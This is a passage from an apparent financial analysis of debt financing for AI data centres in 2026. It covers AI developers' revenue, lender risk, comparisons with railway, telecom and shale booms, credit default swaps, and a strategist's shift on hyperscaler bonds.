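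The cloud companies' results support Gray's view. Gerut reported that Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter. Customers had also signed orders worth $567.7 billion with Alphabet, and companies do not usually commit that much money to something they can easily get elsewhere. But some of the biggest customers are AI developers that pay partly with their investors' money. Payments from businesses and households must eventually support all the investment in AI, so the developers' own revenue is a better test than the cloud companies' results.

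Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue rose twelvefold in a year, but its growth was no longer parabolic, because Anthropic added less in the third quarter ($5.4 billion) than in the second (about $6.8 billion).

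Too little computing may have held it back. Anthropic bought a lot of capacity on short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than its long-term deals, and largely for this reason an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. A company pays such prices when it has customers waiting. This is the best support for Gray's claim that demand was running ahead of supply. It also shows that being short of capacity is expensive, and that a developer can grow by 47% in three months without making more money. (The loss included $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19%.)

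OpenAI's figures support Griffin. In early October it told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, after earlier indicating $70 billion for September, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). Annualised revenue, or run rate, is revenue over a short period scaled up to a year, so a company that earns $4.2 billion in a month has a run rate of about $50 billion. OpenAI would not say exactly how it calculates the figure. Even so, the Financial Times still saw rapid growth in it, and Bloomberg understood OpenAI to expect $70 billion after all, according to a summary by Рождественская (2026) for the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

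*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20% below the company's target. It had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cited people inside the company who said customers had stopped increasing their spending. A shortage of computing cannot explain that as easily as it might explain Anthropic's slowdown.

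Two flat months are a short record, and part of the cause was a new model that some early users disliked. OpenAI said that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing fast. Customers disappointed with OpenAI could also switch to Anthropic or Google, which would keep their spending within the AI industry. But that would do little to help a lender that had financed a data centre rented by OpenAI.

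OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in roughly $118 billion a year, if Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is multiplied by four. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Gartner that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. If the estimate covers the five years from 2026, they need an average of $1.7 trillion a year, about 14 times what the two developers take in.

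The comparison leaves out the money that Meta makes from better-aimed advertisements and Microsoft from office software, which may be large but which nobody reports separately as AI revenue. Lenders, who are repaid first, also do not need a 12% return. But data-centre owners cannot collect all of the $118 billion, because the developers also have to pay their staff. Current revenue is still far too small for what the companies are building, and the investment pays off only if revenue keeps growing very quickly for several years. Gartner thought that more than $3.5 trillion of spending might be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030.

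Two other investors took positions between Griffin's and Gray's. Howard Marks of Oaktree Capital doubted that this was a true bubble, because people in a bubble are oblivious to the risk, and everyone was asking about it. His point about mood is fair, but cautious investors can still overpay. Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, wanted data centres built faster so that computing would become cheaper, 澎湃新闻 reported. Cheaper computing would help the economy and every company that uses AI, but it would also reduce the rent that owners of existing data centres need to repay their loans.

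### A few customers with very large orders

With signed orders, suppliers have a promise of payment rather than uncertain demand, but a few AI developers made many of the largest promises. OpenAI accounts for half of Oracle's orders, or about $319 billion. That is more than six years of OpenAI's revenue at November's rate, and OpenAI also has to pay other suppliers.

OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the third quarter. Its annualized revenue run rate was $50 billion, so it took in at most about $12.5 billion that quarter and spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue. It expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion in hand, which would last almost three years at that pace. It should be able to pay its suppliers for some time, but many of the contracts run for longer than three years. By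 December it was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the valuation it asked for.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of $68 billion in the third quarter. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised another $81 billion by going public in November. The fall in technology shares had not yet cut off the money it needs to pay for its data centres. In early December its shares were 45% above their offer price.

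Some of Anthropic's plans could hurt other borrowers. It is building up its own dedicated capacity, called Anthropic Direct, to replace the expensive short-term computing it now buys. The suppliers of that computing are earning unusually high rents, which will end when the new sites open. A lender who looked only at the third quarter would overestimate what the suppliers' chips can earn in 2028.

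Adding up the orders that different companies report also exaggerates demand. Suppose Anthropic orders $10 billion of computing from a cloud company. The cloud company rents $5 billion of it from a neocloud, and the neocloud orders $3 billion of chips from Nvidia. The three suppliers then report $18 billion of orders in total, although Anthropic will pay only $10 billion. If Anthropic pays late, all three suppliers are affected.

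CoreWeave has become less dependent on one buyer. Microsoft provided 67% of its revenue in 2025, while its largest customer provided 40% in the first half of 2026. Microsoft can pay for its existing contracts whatever happens to AI. But Cape Fear Advisors noted that Microsoft can also build its own data centres, and that CoreWeave's annual report names it as a competitor. This makes it harder for CoreWeave to win further contracts from Microsoft.

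### What falling prices do to a fixed debt

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from tokens, the small pieces of text and other data that its models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers pay per token, so this revenue equals price times use. Between the second and third quarters, lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so greater use must have added about $6 billion, ten times the loss from lower prices. OpenAI had no comparable growth in use to offset any price cuts of its own.

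A lower price per token does not necessarily harm a data-centre owner. If better software lets a chip process twice as many tokens in an hour, the price per token can halve and the chip still earns the same. The owner is at risk if the price of an hour of computing falls, because the loan payment stays at $244 million.

Suppose the $1 billion of equipment earns $300 million in its first year after running costs, which is more than the payment. If its earnings then fall by 10% a year, it earns about $1,229 million over five years, just enough to cover the $1,219 million the company owes if the company saves the early surplus. If they fall by 30% a year, it earns only $832 million. A lender who checked only the first year's results would see no difference between the two cases.

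According to CoreWeave's chief executive, rents were instead rising in the summer of 2026. That is consistent with demand exceeding supply, and it supports Gray. But the companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to end the shortage. New chips also do more work for the same electricity, so once enough of them are running, owners of old chips will have to charge less to attract customers. The borrowers most at risk are those whose contracts end just after the new capacity opens.

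### Railways, telecoms and shale

Investors have lent heavily for new equipment before, and the results for lenders varied a great deal.

| Boom | Main borrowers | Life of the assets | Use of capacity in the slump | What lenders got back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways, 1870s | Railway companies with no other business | Decades | Trains kept running, often with too little traffic | Often new bonds that paid less, after years of waiting |
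| Telecoms, late 1990s | New network operators and a few large groups | Decades for fibre, much less for electronics | Less than 5% of US fibre, by estimates at the time | About 36 cents on the dollar at WorldCom, less at many smaller companies |
| Shale oil and gas, 2010s | Mostly junk-rated producers | Years, but output drops by more than half in the first | Wells kept pumping at a much lower price | About 6 cents on unsecured bonds of producers that failed in 2015 |
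| AI, 2026 | Hyperscalers with large profits, and neoclouds | Three to nine years for chips, decades for buildings | No slump in use so far | No large default so far |

Loans can fail even when the assets they finance prove useful, as happened with US railways in the 1870s. Kay Giesecke and colleagues, who studied 150 years of US corporate bonds, found that bonds worth 36% of the market defaulted between 1873 and 1875, most of them issued by railways. The country went on using the track for generations, but the companies had borrowed more than the early traffic could support, and the revenue from later traffic came too late to cover the interest they owed.

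The comparison with railways fits CoreWeave far better than Alphabet, which has an advertising business to fall back on. But it understates the risk to CoreWeave's lenders. When a railway spent three years in bankruptcy, its lenders still had a claim on track with decades of use left in it. CoreWeave's lenders assume its chips will last six years, so a bankruptcy of the same length would take up half of the chips' assumed life.

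Gray's contrast with telecoms is correct but incomplete. Network companies laid fibre well ahead of demand, and engineers then found ways to send far more data down each strand, so prices collapsed. Companies use AI chips as soon as they have a building with power for them. But a telecom company could leave spare fibre in the ground at little cost until customers arrived. If demand for AI arrives five years late, today's chips will be nearly worthless, and somebody will have to buy new ones to meet it.

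High credit ratings did little to protect lenders to telecom companies. WorldCom sold almost $12 billion of bonds in May 2001, then the largest corporate bond sale in US history. It was still rated investment grade the following spring, but went bankrupt in July 2002. WorldCom's accounts were fraudulent, so it is a poor model for the hyperscalers, whose figures are true but hard to interpret. But many honest telecom companies also defaulted, because the same fall in prices hit all of them.

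A JPMorgan study, which Shuli Ren summarised in Advisor Perspectives' *Tech Cowboys, Slow Your Credit Binge. But Don’t Stop* in November 2025, seems to support a more optimistic answer. The bank looked at three surges of investment-grade borrowing and found that only one, the shale boom of 2014 and 2015, ended badly for credit. After oil prices crashed, rating agencies cut many energy companies to junk, and spreads jumped. The other two financed telecom mergers in 2017 and more recent healthcare takeovers.

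The telecom case in JPMorgan's study is therefore not the one in which bondholders lost most of their money. The difference matters because a company that borrows to buy a rival immediately gains customers and cash flow. The purchase also adds no capacity to the industry, so it does not push prices down. AI companies are borrowing to build, and the only one of the study's three cases that involved borrowing to build is the one that went wrong. One case proves little, but the study is much weaker reassurance about AI than two good outcomes out of three suggest. It does support the narrower point that the bond market can absorb a large, sudden increase in debt when the borrowers' income holds up.

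Shale oil producers are probably the closest match for the neoclouds. A shale well, like a chip, earns most of its money early, so producers had to keep borrowing and drilling to maintain their output. When oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, lenders stopped funding new wells and income from the old ones fell. Moody's found that banks with a claim on the oil reserves of producers that failed in 2015 recovered about 81% of their money, while holders of unsecured bonds recovered 6%. CoreWeave's lenders are similarly split between those with a claim on its assets and those without one.

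The comparison with oil producers is weaker on price. Producers sold their unhedged oil at the world market price, while CoreWeave's customers have agreed to pay for years ahead. A neocloud with a long contract from Meta is safer than an unhedged driller was. A neocloud with a contract from a developer that loses money faces the risk that its customer cannot pay, instead of the risk of a falling price.

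The same crash did much less damage to the largest oil companies. ExxonMobil's debt more than doubled in a few years, and in April 2016 it lost the AAA rating from S&P that it had held for decades, but it kept paying its lenders in full.

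## How did investors change what they held?

Investors as a group owned far more AI debt at the end of November 2026 than in January, because companies had sold $599 billion of it and the biggest borrowers had few old bonds to repay. An investor who wanted to own less had to find someone else willing to buy.

Many investors worried about an AI bubble long before they stopped buying hyperscalers' bonds. In February, 23% of the investment-grade investors whom Bank of America surveyed named a bubble as their biggest concern, up from 9% in December, according to Bloomberg's *‘AI Bubble’ Becomes Credit’s Biggest Scare, BofA Survey Shows* (2026). That month, orders for hyperscalers' new bonds were almost five times the amount on sale. An investor can think a bubble is the worst thing that could happen and still buy the bonds because a bubble seems unlikely.

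Diameter Capital Partners was the credit fund whose letter, quoted by Blakeley, said the technology industry might be "too complacent" about "unlimited debt capital", according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) ("AI borrowing surges and Wall Street's credit market begins to worry"). Its managing partners, Scott Goodwin and Jonathan Lewinsohn, began to have doubts about the financing of $5.5 trillion of AI construction after visiting the San Francisco Bay Area earlier in 2026. They also wrote that not every business model was sound. Any trades Diameter made as a result are unknown, as are those of Alchemy, which was rethinking its strategy.

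Savers kept giving bond managers money to invest. In one week in the second half of October, bond funds took in $12.1 billion, their 78th weekly inflow in a row, according to Bank of America figures that 李 reported in *美银Hartnett：“战术避险”至11月中旬，短期判断取决于“三大条件”*. Managers who receive new money have to buy something, and those whose results are compared with an index take a risk if they leave out some of its largest borrowers. This may explain part of the gap between what managers said about AI and what they owned.

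### Selling, waiting and choosing more carefully

A worried bondholder can sell, but selling $10 million of bonds with a spread of 130 basis points means giving up $130,000 a year in interest above what Treasuries pay, plus whatever discount the dealer asks. If the company never defaults, the seller has paid for protection they didn't need. Insurers have another reason to hold on, because they generally carry highly rated bonds at cost and report a loss only when they sell.

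Refusing to buy new bonds is easier than selling old ones. Late in 2025, Robert Cohen of the bond manager DoubleLine said he was "on alert" and cautious about adding technology debt, according to Reuters' *DoubleLine Wary Of AI Funding Wave*. He worried that a large, unproven industry would change the risk of the whole investment-grade market. If a fund stops buying while the market grows, its share of AI debt shrinks even if it sells nothing.

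Other investors will buy, but only at a higher yield. They might wait even if they like a bond, said John Yovanovic of MetLife Investment Management. He said banks and borrowers had been frank that they did not mind paying wider spreads on the next deal or seeing the bonds they had already sold fall in price, so the first buyers could expect an early loss.

A fund that keeps $10 million in Treasuries for six months while it waits to buy hyperscaler bonds gives up $57,500 in interest if the bonds pay a spread of 115 basis points. If the spread then rises to 130 and the fund buys, it earns an extra $15,000 a year and needs almost four years to recover the lost interest. If the spread narrows instead, buying later won't recover it.

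Shorter bonds lose less value when yields rise. If yields go from 6% to 7%, a two-year bond loses less than 2% of its value and a thirty-year bond loses about 12%. But in July the median spread on hyperscalers' bonds was 60 basis points for maturities of five to seven years and 118 for those of more than 20 years, so choosing the shorter bonds cost an investor $58,000 a year on $10 million. The investor also has to reinvest sooner, possibly at a lower yield. A short loan to a neocloud also makes it more likely that the company will have to refinance at a bad time.

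Several large investors had become more selective about borrowers and projects by late October. KKR was avoiding data centres in remote places, which would be hard to use for anything else once the lease ended, and Carlyle had turned down several recent deals. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, said his firm held less data-centre debt than its benchmark. One hedge fund rejected a deal after finding that a party to the contract could withdraw if the project was more than three months late. Such clauses had become more worrying since September, when Oracle sent a *force majeure* notice, which invokes events outside a company's control, to postpone payments on its delayed New Mexico site.

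Choosing stronger borrowers protects investors less than the borrowers' credit ratings suggest, because those companies increasingly support the debt of weaker ones. Tucker Roberts, an analyst at the trading firm Citadel Securities, thought hyperscalers and chipmakers would have to use guarantees or long contracts to support much of the debt that neoclouds still needed to raise. An investor who sells CoreWeave's bonds and buys Meta's is lending to a far safer company, but Meta still depends on the AI boom and is one of CoreWeave's main customers. Roberts expected a shortage of investors willing to take more risk on the same few companies.

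### What it costs to buy protection

An investor who wants to keep a bond can insure it with a credit default swap. In October the cost of five-year protection on Meta's debt reached a record 108 basis points, or $108,000 a year for $10 million of debt. Suppose a fund owns $10 million of five-year Meta bonds that have a spread of 130 basis points, roughly the average for hyperscalers that month, and would be worth 40 cents on the dollar after a default.

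| Share of the bonds insured | Cost per year | Spread left per year | Loss if Meta defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $130,000 | $6m |
| Half | $54,000 | $76,000 | $3m |
| All | $108,000 | $22,000 | None |

A fund that fully insures its bond owns something close to a Treasury and earns an extra $22,000 a year for holding a bond that is harder to sell. It might as well buy the Treasury. Insuring half makes more sense for a fund that wants some of the spread but could not bear the full loss.

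Hedging could have worked out worse than in this example. If the fund had bought the bonds in July at a spread of 60 basis points and waited until October to insure all of them, protection would have cost $48,000 a year more than the entire spread. Protection also covers only the borrower named in the contract. A swap on Meta would not pay out if Beignet Investor, which borrowed for the Hyperion data centre, defaulted while Meta kept paying its debts.

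Insurance against a CoreWeave default was so expensive that buying it was itself a gamble. In mid-October, a buyer had to pay $1.82 million upfront and $125,000 a quarter to protect $10 million of debt, according to Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading*. If CoreWeave didn't default, the buyer would pay $4.32 million over five years. If it defaulted after one year and its bonds were worth 40 cents on the dollar, the buyer would have paid $2.32 million and would collect $6 million.

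Many investors bought protection against default. Trading in swaps on Oracle, SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and Nvidia averaged more than $9 billion a week in September, up from less than $2 billion in July, according to Morgan Stanley. Worry about AI debt did not necessarily grow as much, because every swap has a seller as well as a buyer, the total includes investors closing old positions, and SpaceX's swaps had begun trading only in late June. The rise in prices is better evidence of worry, because it means that buyers were keener than sellers. Protection on Oracle rose from 144 basis points at the start of the year to 322 in October.

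Some buyers owned no AI bonds. According to 李's *AI债务风险引发对冲潮* (2026) ("AI debt risk sets off a wave of hedging"), Jim Caron of Morgan Stanley Investment Management said that demand also came from managers of share and mixed portfolios who wanted to protect their technology shares. They could have bought put options, which gain value when a share falls, but Manish Kabra of the bank Société Générale noted that these become very expensive when the share price is volatile.

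Credit default swaps on the large technology companies may do little to protect their shareholders. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October, so a fund holding $10 million of them lost $1.26 million that day, but lenders hardly reacted. Over the three months to early December, spreads on the bonds of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft rose by a median of 15 basis points. If swap prices rose by the same amount, $10 million of five-year protection gained about $60,000, less about $27,000 in payments over the quarter. Swaps on weaker companies move much more, but they also cost more, and they protect Alphabet shareholders only if trouble at those companies spreads to Alphabet.

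### Hartnett's reversal

Michael Hartnett, an investment strategist at Bank of America, went from betting against hyperscaler bonds to recommending them in just under a year. In November 2025 he advised clients to *short* the bonds, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. He argued that the companies' cash flow could no longer support their race to build, according to *Time to short hyperscaler bonds, not stocks* (2025). The bonds' spreads had risen from 50 basis points in September towards 80, and he thought they had passed their low point.

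By late October 2026 he put the spread at about 130 basis points. If both figures cover the same bonds, an investor who had shorted $10 million of ten-year bonds and put the proceeds in Treasuries gained about $350,000 as the spread widened. The investor had to pay the bonds' owner about $80,000 for the extra interest the bonds earned over Treasuries, which left $270,000 before fees. This trade did much better than betting against investment-grade bonds as a whole. Bank of America's outlook for 2026 (Bowler, Flanagan and colleagues, 2025) had also recommended that broader bet, but by early November investment-grade bonds had returned slightly more than Treasuries.

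On 29 October Hartnett's team called technology companies' investment-grade bonds "diamonds in the rough". 卜 reported in *美银Hartnett：AI与ABB的矛盾正在引爆，科技股真正的解压窗口要等到明年* that their returns relative to other investment-grade bonds were the worst in 30 years, and that long-dated bonds from companies such as Meta, Amazon and Alphabet yielded between 6% and 8%. The team favoured these bonds only relative to other bonds. Hartnett still expected large investors to own few bonds in general, because he thought governments would go on borrowing heavily.

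He had complained about the companies' weak cash flow in 2025, and he expected it to get worse. The bank forecast that the hyperscalers' free cash flow would fall from $240 billion in 2024 to minus $180 billion in 2027. But the amount lenders were paid to accept weak cash flow had changed.

Two investors can agree about a bond's risk and still take opposite sides. Suppose both think that a hyperscaler has a 1% chance of defaulting each year and that its lenders would lose 60% of their money if it did. The average loss is then 60 basis points a year. Both want another 40 basis points for uncertainty and for the difficulty of selling the bond, so they consider a spread of 100 fair. The investor who is offered 80 should sell, and the one who is offered 130 should buy.

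This explains Hartnett's reversal only if the fair spread rose more slowly than the actual one. The companies did become riskier, since they owed much more. Brill calculated that the hyperscalers' debt had grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly EBITDA had grown by $323 billion. That is only about $1.13 of new debt for each extra dollar of yearly EBITDA, which is low for investment-grade companies. Yet the extra 50 basis points of spread were enough to cover the losses if an additional 0.8% of borrowers defaulted each year, about four times the long-run rate for investment-grade companies. For someone who could hold the bonds to maturity, Hartnett's second recommendation looks as reasonable as his first.

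Holding the bonds was riskier for investors who might have to sell before they matured. At a spread of 130 basis points, a ten-year bond earns enough extra interest in a year to offset a widening of about 19 basis points. A week earlier, Hartnett had advised clients to stay defensive until the middle of November and said hyperscaler spreads would become a serious danger at 200 basis points. A move from 130 to 200 would cut the price of a ten-year bond by about 5%, nearly four times the extra interest it earns in a year.

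### Would a higher yield change their minds?

A higher yield can persuade investors who object to a bond's price, but it may not persuade those who doubt that the borrowing can last, because it makes the borrower weaker. Yovanovic and Hartnett talked mainly about price, while Goodwin and Lewinsohn questioned whether the money would keep coming. KKR's objection to a remote data centre would remain even if the bonds paid two percentage points more, because the building would still be hard to reuse.

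At the end of November, Brill wrote that current yields could be "a generational opportunity" in technology and AI, but he was keeping cash back because he expected the bonds to get cheaper. Invesco may own the debt he was writing about, which would give him a reason to encourage optimism, though less reason to tell other investors to wait. He thought the main danger was building ahead of demand, even if the hyperscalers could pay their debts. He wrote that lenders were responding by asking for quicker repayment, better lease terms and more collateral, and by preferring finished projects to those still under construction.

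Brill concluded that the pace of AI construction depends partly on lenders' willingness to keep buying debt. This fits smaller developers better than the hyperscalers, which have so far kept borrowing as their costs rose. By late October at least 18 data-centre financings in the junk-bond and loan markets yielded 10% or more. Sales of bonds backed by data-centre rents and mortgages were about $22 billion, roughly the same as a year earlier, although the industry was building far more. Some developers had probably borrowed elsewhere, but Carolyn Campbell, a strategist at Morgan Stanley, said such bonds became much harder to issue once yields approached 8%. Banks also had less room to lend. The head of technology lending at a large European bank said the bank was close to its limit, and that passing on its existing loans or their risk to other investors could take five months.

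If enough lenders hold out for better terms, they can make the borrowing unsustainable even though none of them thought it was. Suppose a developer borrows $1 billion for a data centre that earns $90 million a year after running costs and wear. At 7%, the interest is $70 million a year and the project makes money. At 11%, the interest is $110 million and the developer should not build it. In October, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer lenders a bigger discount and more interest on a $5 billion loan to the neocloud Volta Infrastructure Holdings, which raised the loan's yield above 11%.
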